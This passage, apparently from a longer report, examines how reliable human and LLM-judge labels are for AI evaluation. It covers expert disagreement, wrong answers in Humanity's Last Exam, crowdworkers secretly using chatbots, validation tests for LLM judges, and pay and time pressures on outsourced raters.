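Agreement was much lower when experts had to judge which research was worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) describes a benchmark for which ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by a language model. Some proposals were outside the specialty of the researcher scoring them. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores.

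Baig and colleagues checked each researcher's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The paper's headline improvement, from 53% to 68%, comes from combining discussion with a filter for strong confidence. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with outsiders. The rise among confident researchers, from 59% to 68%, could also be due to chance, since it is based on 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after.

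The finished benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence about both. That researcher's preference serves as the correct label. To estimate how often other experts would agree, the team randomly drew a score for each proposal from the other two researchers' scores and checked which proposal scored higher. Excluding ties, the result matched the label 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, limited to pairs in which one other researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

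This filter relied on the first researcher's own confidence and scores, whereas the filter for HelpSteer2-Preference removed pairs that raters disagreed about. The 77% is therefore fairly trustworthy, though the team chose the criteria after checking that they raised agreement, and the figure applies only to the clearest pairs. The paper calls it the "accuracy" of human experts, which is too generous, because the label records one researcher's opinion and not how well the research turned out.

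### An exam with wrong answers

An expert's mistake does more damage when it becomes part of an answer key. Humanity's Last Exam is a widely used test of 2,500 very difficult questions from many subjects, organised by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report that the experts who wrote the questions first had to show that leading models got them wrong. Expert reviewers then rated each question, but they did not have to verify the full reasoning behind the answer if that would take more than five minutes. In a second round, reviewers chose the best questions. After the release, the organisers offered a bounty for reporting errors, which was limited to major ones according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Results*.

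A filter that keeps only the questions models fail also keeps questions with wrong reference answers. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong reference answer, and models find the true answer to 80% of all questions. The filter removes 760 of the 950 sound questions. It removes almost none of the 50 faulty ones, because a model that gives the true answer to one of these is marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%, so the people who review the remaining questions need to be unusually thorough.

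In 2025 FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, examined the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam with a team of experts and its own tools. It found that published, peer-reviewed evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers, with a margin of error of 3.7 points (quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, 2025). One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the exam's answer was oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson and predict that it would be a solid, and published figures for the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

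The 29% figure may overstate the share of false answers, because a conflict with one published paper does not prove an answer wrong. The organisers responded with their own checks, and in the revised paper Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with 15.4% of answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting expert were enough to flag a question, a rule they consider close to FutureHouse's method.

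They also argue that 18% is normal for difficult tests, since physicians often disagree about complex health topics. This is a weak defence because their own instructions required every question to have a single, objectively correct answer. If 18% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that knew everything would score about 82%.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the Chinese company Alibaba, is the most extensive correction. The team had outside experts check the question, answer and reasoning of each item separately. It also had several language models attempt each question eight times, to find items where the models' answers strongly disagreed with the answer key. Only 668 of the 2,500 items passed unchanged. Experts repaired another 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many items had faults other than a wrong answer, such as ambiguous wording, and the team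 set aside anything it could not settle, so these numbers do not mean that three quarters of the answers were wrong.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. Zhai and colleagues treat the models' behaviour as evidence that the repairs are sound, but this is partly circular because the experts had seen models' attempts and suggested repairs before deciding. If the models shared a mistake, a repair could have introduced it into the answer key and raised their scores.

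Physics has similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found 16 reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible, an error rate of 16% (95% interval about 10% to 25%). The sample contained only questions that required several steps of reasoning, so the rate may differ for simple recall.

### Which remedies work

More time helps when the rater can find the answer. The story questions in Wen and colleagues' study came from the QuALITY dataset, for which Pang and colleagues (2022) tested readers with and without time pressure. Unhurried readers answered 93.5% of questions correctly, while people under tight time limits could answer only about half of them.

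The low agreement among the safety researchers suggests that time helps less with questions of judgment. Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and had a language model classify the reasons for disagreement. One person had misread the proposal in 17% of cases, both found the text confusing in 6%, and one didn't know about relevant earlier work in 9%. More careful reading and a literature search might settle these cases, which make up about a third of the total. In another 44%, the researchers disagreed about what would work or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and these disagreements can persist however much the researchers read.

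Raters can still be misled when they have sources to consult. According to one answer in Humanity's Last Exam, pharmacists have an hour to use a single-dose ampule after opening it in a sterile environment. FutureHouse and an independent expert concluded that the official standard allows an hour only for vials and that ampules must be used immediately. The mistake may have come from a slide on a California regulator's website, which AI search tools also tend to repeat. A rater who checked the answer online could easily have found the slide and approved the answer. Wen and colleagues' raters had the right source, the story itself, but the models' answers could still mislead them by citing fragments that seemed to support the wrong answer.

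A second expert can catch what the first one missed, but the result depends on how their opinions are combined. Suppose three experts review an answer key and each wrongly objects to 5% of the sound answers. At least one of them will object to 14% of the sound answers, but two or more will object to fewer than 1%. Flagging every objection catches more of the real errors but also rejects many good questions, which may explain part of the gap between FutureHouse's figure and the organisers'. A single objection is best treated as a reason to look more closely. Even so, more than a quarter of the exam remained unsettled after two independent repair teams and a final round of expert decisions, partly because some questions needed specialists whom Alibaba's team did not have.

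Splitting a task into smaller parts can make it manageable for a less skilled person. In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024), a language model divided faulty programs into simpler sections, and non-experts repaired 33.3% more of them and worked 3.3 times as fast. The study measured repairs rather than ratings, but repairing a program also requires finding its errors.

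Smaller judgments are not always easier, though. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* compared independent rounds of human error marking on translations from WMT's 2023 contest. The marks from two rounds overlapped with an F1 score of 0.51, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor ones, and only 0.10 for passages with no errors. The paper also cites Song and colleagues (2025), whose raters agreed more about which of two translations was better when they marked them side by side. Seeing translations side by side had also helped Karpinska and colleagues' crowdworkers.

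A newer remedy is to have a language model point out possible errors before the rater decides. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to write critiques of computer code. Raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on code with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code and identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. It also reported bugs that did not exist. Contractors who worked with a critic model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

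The 63% itself comes from human ratings, and a persuasive critique can be wrong. Tests on bugs that contractors had inserted are better evidence, because the researchers knew what the critic was supposed to find. However, inserted bugs may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes.

Debate between models is a related method. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story, while software marked which quotations were genuine. People who had not read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. The method suits questions that a quotation can settle, and it would probably help less with disagreements about which research is worth doing.

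In translation, raters who start from a model's suggested error marks work faster and mark more errors. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites two studies from 2025. In one, by Zouhar and colleagues, assisted raters marked 1.6 errors per segment, compared with 0.5 without help. They also agreed more, and the cost fell by 24% because they could skip segments in which the model had found no errors. In the other, by Riley and colleagues, correcting a model's marks took up to 12% less time than marking from scratch and improved quality. But raters who just accepted the model's suggestions would also mark more errors and agree more, and no human checks the skipped segments for errors the model missed.

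## Raters who use AI, and AI models used to check raters

Some raters use AI with the researcher's knowledge, as when they correct error marks suggested by a model, but others use it secretly. A rater can paste two answers into a chatbot and submit its choice, and the label looks the same as one based on ten minutes of reading. Researchers have also begun to use language models to check raters. When both happen in one project, researchers may count a model's labels as human judgment and then use them to test other models or other people.

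### How many raters use AI

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of the crowdworkers in their study had used a language model to summarise abstracts. They recruited the workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and based the estimate on keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text. The figure may not apply to rating, because people often give summaries to chatbots to write, while choosing between two answers takes one click. It also dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release.

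Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had used crowdworkers to collect written answers, 44 had noticed AI-generated ones. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who have had more chances to notice. The survey doesn't show how many crowdworkers use AI, since some researchers never check, and those who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. Nine of the 155 admitted using generative AI to fill in the survey.

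AI use also occurs in commercial rating work. In September 2026 Cox reported that several contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor said this happens "all the time". Another, who admitted using AI, shared a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. These reports are good evidence that some contractors use AI in this work, but they rely on too few people, all anonymous, to establish how common it is in projects that may employ more than ten thousand.

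### Why copied labels look reliable

Raters who secretly copy a chatbot can raise agreement without making the labels more accurate. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, and each is right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two of them agree on 62.5% of pairs. If 40% of the raters instead copy a chatbot that is also right 75% of the time and gives everyone the same answer, two randomly chosen raters are both copying 16% of the time, and then they always agree. In all other cases they still agree on 62.5% of pairs, so overall agreement rises to 68.5%. If both answers win equally often, kappa rises from 0.25 to 0.37.

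The damage appears when the researcher combines labels. The majority vote of three independent raters is right on 84% of pairs, but only 75% if all three copy the chatbot, because their labels then amount to one opinion. One contractor told Cox they sometimes deliberately picked the worst answer. Such sabotage is easier to notice, because a rater who does this will often disagree with colleagues.

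Labels that raters copy from a chatbot cannot show what people prefer or whether an LLM judge agrees with people. If the raters copied the model that serves as the judge, the researcher would be comparing the model with itself. Copying would improve the labels if the chatbot were right more often than the raters, but the researcher could have bought the chatbot's labels for much less.

Some uses of AI leave the judgment to the rater. Of 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues which uses they would accept, 22 mentioned editing or correcting grammar. A rater who has a model edit a written critique still chooses the score, but one who reads only a model's summary of the two answers gives up part of the judgment, because the summary may leave out an error such as a wrong dose.

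### Safeguards and false accusations

The 44 researchers who had noticed AI use most often cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work (28 researchers each). Reviewers who check OpenAI's contractors look for similar signs, such as repetitive words and certain punctuation. Style can reveal AI use only in written comments, so checks on scores and choices have to rely on speed and the pattern of the labels. Zhang, Pang and colleagues' payment rule uses that pattern by giving no credit for agreement that a model's label already explains.

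Detection software is little help. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use GPTZero or any other detector because they are unreliable, and only five of the 44 researchers had used one. Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that detectors get much worse when someone has paraphrased the text or the subject is unfamiliar. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and the document forbids them to tell the contractor why they are suspicious. Withholding the reasons makes it harder for contractors to avoid the signs reviewers look for, but it also gives an innocent contractor nothing specific to rebut.

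Neither Cox nor the survey measured how often reviewers accuse honest raters, but even a low error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use AI, and reviewers catch 80% of them but also wrongly accuse 5% of the others. They will accuse 80 raters who used AI and 45 who didn't, so 36% of the accused are innocent. If 400 of the 1,000 used AI, about 9% of the accused would be innocent. Mercor says it acts only when it has confirmed AI use, but it did not tell Cox what counts as confirmation.

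In the survey, 17 of the 44 researchers had rejected submissions they thought were AI-generated, and seven had withheld payment. Velutharambath and colleagues object to punishing people on such evidence. They suggest reporting results both with and without the suspected answers, which protects the study without requiring proof that anyone used AI. Very fast work is a fair reason to exclude an answer even if the crowdworker did not use AI.

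Prevention is therefore better than detection, though no method prevents all AI use. Of the 31 researchers who had taken precautions, 21 warned crowdworkers against using AI, 19 added attention checks and 10 disabled copying and pasting. Disabling copying and pasting makes AI less convenient, but it doesn't stop someone with a second device. Language models can also pass standard quality checks, and a warning may give people the idea of using AI. Short, interesting and fairly paid tasks reduce the temptation. Supervised sessions and small in-house teams give researchers much more control, but they cost more and leave fewer people to choose from.

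### When raters see a model's suggestions

Some projects show raters a model's labels and ask them to correct any mistakes. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. The main task used 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five people read each excerpt and chose all the labels that applied from a list of 20, such as "not wanting to get the virus".

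One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw GPT-4's labels as a list of suggested tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen.

| Result | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels that at least three of five raters also chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4 labels that all five raters also chose | 8% | 28–38% |
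| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

Raters who saw suggestions took longer on average, perhaps because they also had to say how helpful the suggestions were. They were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the task better. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the other raters, so a researcher who relied on such checks would not have noticed the suggestions' influence.

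The suggestions also gave GPT-4 a much higher score, because they changed the labels that served as the correct answers. Schroeder and colleagues calculated an F1 score for GPT-4's labels against the majority labels of each group. The score was 0.47 against the unassisted group and 0.79 against the group that saw the plain list. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when its own suggestions were on the list.

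The shift could alter a study's conclusions. Unassisted raters found people basing their decision on data in 4 of the 200 excerpts, while raters who saw GPT-4's list found this in 19. It is unclear which number is closer to the truth. Raters with 20 labels to consider may overlook some that apply, and a list would remind them. Agreement among the unassisted raters was also low, so their labels are a weak standard. The assisted raters agreed more, but that is not evidence that they were right, because they had all seen the same suggestions.

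The experiment used a deliberately ambiguous task and crowdworkers without special knowledge, so experts might resist suggestions better. A project that needs the extra speed or coverage could still have raters choose a label before they see the model's. It could also withhold suggestions on a random share of items to measure how much the suggestions change the labels.

### Using a model to find inconsistent raters

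*ARTICLE* (Dutta, Pandita and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to identify raters whose own labels are inconsistent, without comparing them with the majority, in order to protect unusual opinions. If most raters of posts about a war come from one side, a filter based on agreement could remove everyone from the other side, even if their labels are coherent.

The method tests how well a language model can predict each rater:

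1. Show the model ten items with the labels the rater gave them.
2. Have it predict the rater's labels for the remaining items.
3. Calculate the F1 score of the predictions.
4. Remove the rater if the score is below a threshold, such as 0.45.

Dutta and colleagues tested this on two sets of online comments that people had rated for offensiveness. At a threshold of 0.45, about 70% of raters remained in one set and 55% in the other. They then had the same model predict the combined labels of Democrats, Republicans and independents. F1 scores on the smaller set were 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.44 to 0.45 after filtering with CrowdTruth, an older measure based on agreement. The gain on the larger set was only about 0.03.

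This is weak evidence that the method finds good raters, because removing the people a model cannot predict tends to make the rest easier for that model to predict, whether or not the removed people were careless. An independent test would use raters already known to be careless, or ask the removed raters to label the same comments again.

The score for an individual can also be very uncertain. The larger set came in batches of 20 comments, so the score for someone who rated only one batch depends on ten predictions. A rater who called every comment offensive would pass, because their ratings would be easy to predict.

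Some of the removed raters look careless. One marked "Can't wait to see you guys" as offensive but did not mark a crude sexual joke. In a less convincing example, the rater accepted a comment that defended abortion rights and insulted religious conservatives, but was offended by one that also opposed government control of abortion while disapproving of abortion itself and calling the "rioting" ridiculous. Dutta and colleagues present this as inconsistent because both comments reject government control, but someone who strongly supports abortion rights could easily give both labels. They acknowledge that the method cannot reliably distinguish justified differences from real inconsistency.

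The raters flagged by different models partly overlapped. The researchers used each model to list the less predictable half of the raters, then compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, the number of names on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The scores were between 0.60 and 0.68. Two random halves would score about 0.33, so the models clearly detect something in common. At a score of 0.60, three quarters of the raters flagged by one model are also flagged by the other, compared with half by chance.

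### Testing whether a model can replace a rater

Before a model checks or replaces people, researchers usually want evidence that it judges at least as well as they do. The alternative annotator test of Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asks whether the model represents a group of raters as well as its own members do. It needs at least three raters and typically 50 to 100 items:

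1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, check whether the model's label or that rater's label matches more of the remaining raters. Ties count for both.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance ε.
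5. Repeat for every rater, correcting for the number of tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance exists because people cost more than models. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.2 for experts. Suppose the model is closer to the other raters on 20 of 100 items, the left-out rater is closer on 25, and they tie on 55. Counting ties for both, their shares are 75% and 80%. If the results are the same for all three raters, the model passes with an allowance of 0.2 and fails with 0.1. A model can therefore pass as a replacement for experts even when it is slightly worse than they are, which may be a sensible trade-off.

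In tests of six models on ten datasets, for each of nine datasets at least one model passed with some form of prompt. No model passed on MT-Bench, in which experts compared chatbot conversations, but that dataset had only 120 items. Results also varied within a dataset of skin lesion images, where all the models tested passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape. Passing on one criterion of a rubric therefore doesn't justify trusting a model on the others.

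The test requires the same people to label many of the same items, which is unusual in preference data. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) proposed a related test that replaces one rater at a time with a model and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha stays about the same. The model passed when rating films but not when judging political claims, though the second result means only that the data did not establish equivalence. A model can also fail this test by agreeing with people too well.

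Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed the need for shared raters. Their test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's, and compares the alphas before and after. Agreement may fall by at most a tenth of the human disagreement:

allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

If human alpha is 0.6, it may therefore fall by 0.04. With one standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 49 of those 71, agreement was higher with the model than without it. Omar and colleagues suggest that when agreement is higher, the model is a better choice than another person from the same group. That is true if the aim is to predict the group's shared judgment, but such a model may also be copying the group's shared mistakes.

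### When people agree poorly

All these tests are hard to interpret when the human raters hardly agree. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (October 2026), researchers at Apple replaced human raters with models one at a time and compared the alphas. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters on scores for Chinese-to-English translations as well as the raters agreed with each other. But human agreement on these scores was well below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667.

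The study's results for passages without errors are an extreme case. When one person's choice of error-free passages was used to test another's, the average F1 was only 0.10. The model Qwen3.5 scored 0.15 against the human raters. This improvement was statistically significant, but it is no reason to trust the model, because the human standard was so low. The study warns that low human agreement makes the alternative annotator test unreliable, and applies this caution to its own results.

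Calderon and colleagues instead expect a model to have more trouble passing the test when people disagree, because noise makes it harder to show whether the model or a human rater is closer to the group. They consider this useful because a failure can be a sign of unclear instructions or unsuitable raters.

But a generous allowance can have the opposite effect. Suppose three experts and a model all label 100 two-way items by tossing coins. When one expert is left out, the model and that expert can differ in how well they match the other two only on items where those two agree, which is about 50. On about half of these, the model and the left-out expert give different labels, and each is equally likely to be the one that matches. The difference between their shares is therefore close to zero, well within the allowance of 0.2 for experts, so the model will almost always pass.

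Omar and colleagues' test has a similar weakness. If a random label replaces one of three human labels, only one of the three pairs is still human, so alpha falls to about a third of its former value. The loss is within the allowance when

2/3 × alpha < 0.1 × (1 − alpha)

which is true for any alpha below 0.13. In simulations, where the test also has to allow for chance, a random model began to pass when human alpha was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That is sensible, but it excludes most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs.

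### Items with more than one acceptable label

Low agreement may also mean that several labels are acceptable. A rater who must call a chatbot answer "harmful" or "fine" may think either label is reasonable, but their choice does not record that. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that making raters pick one label can lead researchers to choose the wrong LLM judge.

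In the following example, two judges label the same answer many times. The first three columns show which labels the raters and the judges accept as reasonable, and the last shows the labels they give when they have to choose one.

| | Only "fine" | Either | Only "harmful" | Choose "harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Judge A | 30% | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Judge B | 70% | 0% | 30% | 30% |

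Judge A agrees exactly with the raters on which labels are reasonable, but when in doubt the raters choose "fine" and the judge chooses "harmful". Judge B matches the raters' forced choices perfectly, so it would win a standard comparison. Suppose a company hides any answer that at least half of people could reasonably call harmful. "Harmful" is a reasonable label for 70% of the raters, so the company should hide this answer, but it would do so only if it used Judge A.

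The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with labels that allowed more than one answer. A simple remedy is to let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option to the form with clear instructions for its use.

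The same problem affects the search for inconsistent raters. Someone who finds both labels reasonable may choose "fine" for one answer and "harmful" for a similar one, and *ARTICLE* could remove them as inconsistent. However, a label can be wrong even if raters find it reasonable.

### Breaking the circle

Researchers use human labels to validate an LLM judge, and may then use that judge to decide which human raters to trust. The labels can get worse even if each step looks reasonable on its own.

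Suppose again that the more polished answer is the better one in 70 of 100 pairs. Six of ten raters always choose the polished answer, and four always choose the better one. An LLM judge that always chooses the polished answer matches the majority vote on every pair, so it passes validation. The researcher then uses it to screen the raters and removes the four who disagree with it on 30 pairs. Average agreement between raters rises from 84% to 100%, and the judge now agrees with every remaining rater, but the raters' average accuracy falls from 82% to 70%.

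The alternative annotator test would not prevent this. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for tasks with separate categories, a model gets the highest possible score by always giving the raters' majority label. If all the raters preferred the more polished answer, a model that always chose the better answer would match them on only 70 pairs and fail, even with the expert allowance.

Real models have biases that could distort such a screen. In *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, people judged how much distress was expressed in posts from six online communities. Some raters shared the community's defining identity, such as being a mother or a veteran, and knew where the posts came from. When these raters saw little or no distress, open models agreed with them only 31 to 44% of the time and usually reported more distress than they did. Raters without that identity, who did not know the source,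 overestimated distress about as often as they underestimated it (18% and 19%). An open model used to screen raters could therefore remove people who shared the community's identity because they reported less distress than it did.

A second model can't independently check the first if the two share a bias. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, Llama's labels agreed more with GPT-4's (an F1 of 0.62) than either model's labels did with those of unassisted people. Adding human labels doesn't help either if the new raters make the same mistakes as the old ones or consult the same chatbot.

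Evidence that comes from neither the raters nor the judge can avoid the circularity of using each to check the other. Omar and colleagues had such evidence for one dataset of small photographs, which came with reference labels. Individual raters were right 94% of the time on average. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but the photographs are easier to judge than most chatbot answers, and the models may have seen the reference labels in training, since the labels have been public since 2009.

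For chatbot answers, the evidence might be a dose from a reference book, the result of running a program, or an error that the researcher has inserted. Researchers should test the raters and the judge separately on items that have such evidence before using either to check the other. The person who prepares the items must avoid using the chatbot under test, or its mistakes could end up in the answer key.

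Matters of taste have no independently verifiable answers, so raters' labels have to be checked against human choices made without AI. A researcher can have a random sample of raters judge some items under supervision and compare the results with their usual work at home. If their labels match a particular chatbot's on 90% of items at home but on only 75% of similar items under supervision, some of the raters have probably been using that chatbot.

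## Pay, time limits and review in outsourced rating work

AI companies buy much of their rating work from suppliers, which recruit the raters and often limit how long they can spend on an item. A bad label may come from carelessness or from too little time, such as five minutes to judge an essay. The company using the label may know little about how the rater worked.

### From the AI company to the rater

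Mercor places tens of thousands of experts in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Google uses GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by Hitachi. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's report on data workers in the United States, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, reports that at least seven staffing firms supply GlobalLogic with workers. So a rater may judge answers for Google under GlobalLogic's direction while a third company pays their wages.

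The report comes from an advocacy group and a union of workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 people, whom they found through social media and workers' networks, and interviewed 15 of them. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the percentages do not describe the whole workforce. But the respondents worked for 28 different suppliers, so it is less likely that one bad employer explains their shared complaints.

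Cox describes what a rater at the end of such a chain can see in Project Lily, one of OpenAI's rating projects. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and gets a real user's prompt without the username. Sometimes a summary of what that user has asked before appears above the prompt, and it may include where they live. OpenAI told Cox that it first runs conversations through a model that removes personal information, and it says in its description of the model that it can remove too much or too little. If the model removes the user's country, the rater may be unable to tell whether the chatbot gave the right emergency number.

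An instruction guide for these contractors describes an excellent answer as accurate, helpful and "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style. A rater can judge warmth in seconds, but checking accuracy may take most of the time available, so a short time limit would mostly cut into the checking. Raters are also harder to compare when they choose their own tasks, because one who picks easy tasks will look more accurate than an equally good colleague who doesn't.

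The next layer is reviewers, who are also contractors. They see the finished rating and how long it took, but not whether the rater looked anything up. They may also know less about the subject than the rater. A business expert who had worked for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without business expertise had marked the expert's work down. The expert said managers didn't handle appeals properly and instead advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks.

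Such a review can make labels worse. Suppose a rater is right on 90% of items with two possible answers, a reviewer is right on 75%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 30% of items, and the rater is right in three quarters of those cases. If the reviewer's decision is final, accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, while the records show the reviewer correcting 30% of the rater's labels.

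An auditor checking such a label later would need the reviewer's decision, the time limit and the version of the instructions the rater had. The version matters because instructions can change quickly. One AI fact checker in the survey described three or four revisions in quick succession, and guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of unusable work. The figure is only one worker's impression, but neither reviewers nor the AI company would identify poor instructions as a cause by looking at the labels.

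### Paying for estimated time

Of the people surveyed, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" for their tasks, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. One rater who fact-checked for a Google project had five minutes for each task, all day. The Guardian reported in September 2025 that GlobalLogic had cut the time for some rating tasks from 30 minutes to 15.

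The estimated time for a task can also determine pay. A rater at Telus, another supplier, described having five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long. Anyone who took ten minutes was paid for five. At $14 an hour, a typical wage for Telus raters in the report, taking twice the estimated time cuts the real wage to $7. On some Outlier projects, a task expired after an hour and the rater got nothing. Under both rules, raters earn less per hour when checking a problem takes them past the time limit.

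Time limits can also change which items get a label. More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped tasks or passed them on because the time was too short, and 33% said they did so every week. If nobody else labels the long answers, the finished dataset will contain too few of them, even if every label in it is correct.

Waiting is often unpaid as well. The median wage in the survey was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, a quarter spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid when there was no work. A worker with the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would average $11.76 an hour.

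Experts have similar trouble with irregular work. The blog Almost Social (March 2026) quoted a passage from The Verge's report on Mercor. In it, workers welcomed an announcement at seven in the evening that tasks were coming. One asked how long the tasks would last, and another asked whether there would be time to sleep. They got no answer and exchanged tips for staying awake. Tired people presumably rate less well, but the passage contains no evidence about their labels. In its statement to Cox, Mercor said that it hires experts for their judgment and invests heavily in systems to make sure they follow project rules.

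Raters also have to guess what counts as good work. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear. Almost a third had been suspended at some point, in most cases without pay. A GlobalLogic worker said raters were expected to be 97% accurate, using documents that did not cover the range of answers they had to rate. Even experts disagree more than a quarter of the time on preference comparisons, so nobody can meet such a target on them by judgment alone. A rater would do better to predict what the reviewer wants, and the company would learn little about the answers from the resulting agreement.

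### Rating outside one's expertise

GlobalLogic's raters could previously skip a prompt if they lacked the expertise to judge the answer, but TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that Google had ended this. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new guidance, which told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip prompts that were missing much of their text, or that contained harmful material for which they had not signed a consent form. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a rater without scientific training could no longer skip. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to give the prompt to somebody better qualified.

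Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which requires no special knowledge. It added that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but, taken together, help the company measure how well its systems work.

The first part of the reply is reasonable if the form asks about format and facts separately. The second part is less reassuring, because a company that measures its systems badly may release the wrong one. Suppose raters compare a new version of a model with the old one on 1,000 prompts, of which 200 need a specialist. The two versions are equally good on the other 800, so each wins half. Specialists would prefer the new version on only 30% of the 200, but laypeople prefer it on 70% because it is better organised. The new version therefore wins 46% of all comparisons if specialists rate those 200 prompts and 54% if laypeople do. The notes about missing expertise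 would solve this problem if the ratings they apply to were left out of the average, but neither article reports what Google does with them.

Inadequate training raises the same concern about easier work. In the survey, 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they had not been properly trained for. The report's headline figure of 87% also includes people who received such tasks only occasionally.

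### Deliberately bad ratings

A contractor who has worked on several AI companies' models told Cox that they either choose answers at random, without paying attention, or deliberately pick the worst one. They wanted to sabotage the training but doubted it made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. This is one anonymous person's account, so it shows that sabotage happens but not how often.

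The contractor is partly right about the effect. One rater among 300 who do equal shares of the work supplies a third of 1% of the labels. But most preference datasets have few labels per item, so the other raters' work makes the bad labels a smaller share of the data without correcting them. Even with three labels per pair, one bad rater lowers accuracy considerably. If three raters are each right 84% of the time and make mistakes independently, their majority vote is right on 93% of pairs. If one of the three chooses at random, the vote is right on 84%, no better than a single honest rater. If that person instead picks what they think is the worse answer, the vote is right on 75%.

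The standard quality checks differ in how well they detect the two habits. Assume the saboteur could identify the better answer 84% of the time, like an honest colleague.

| Check | Honest rater | Chooses at random | Picks the worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on 20 gold pairs | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Agreement with an honest colleague | 73% | 50% | 27% |
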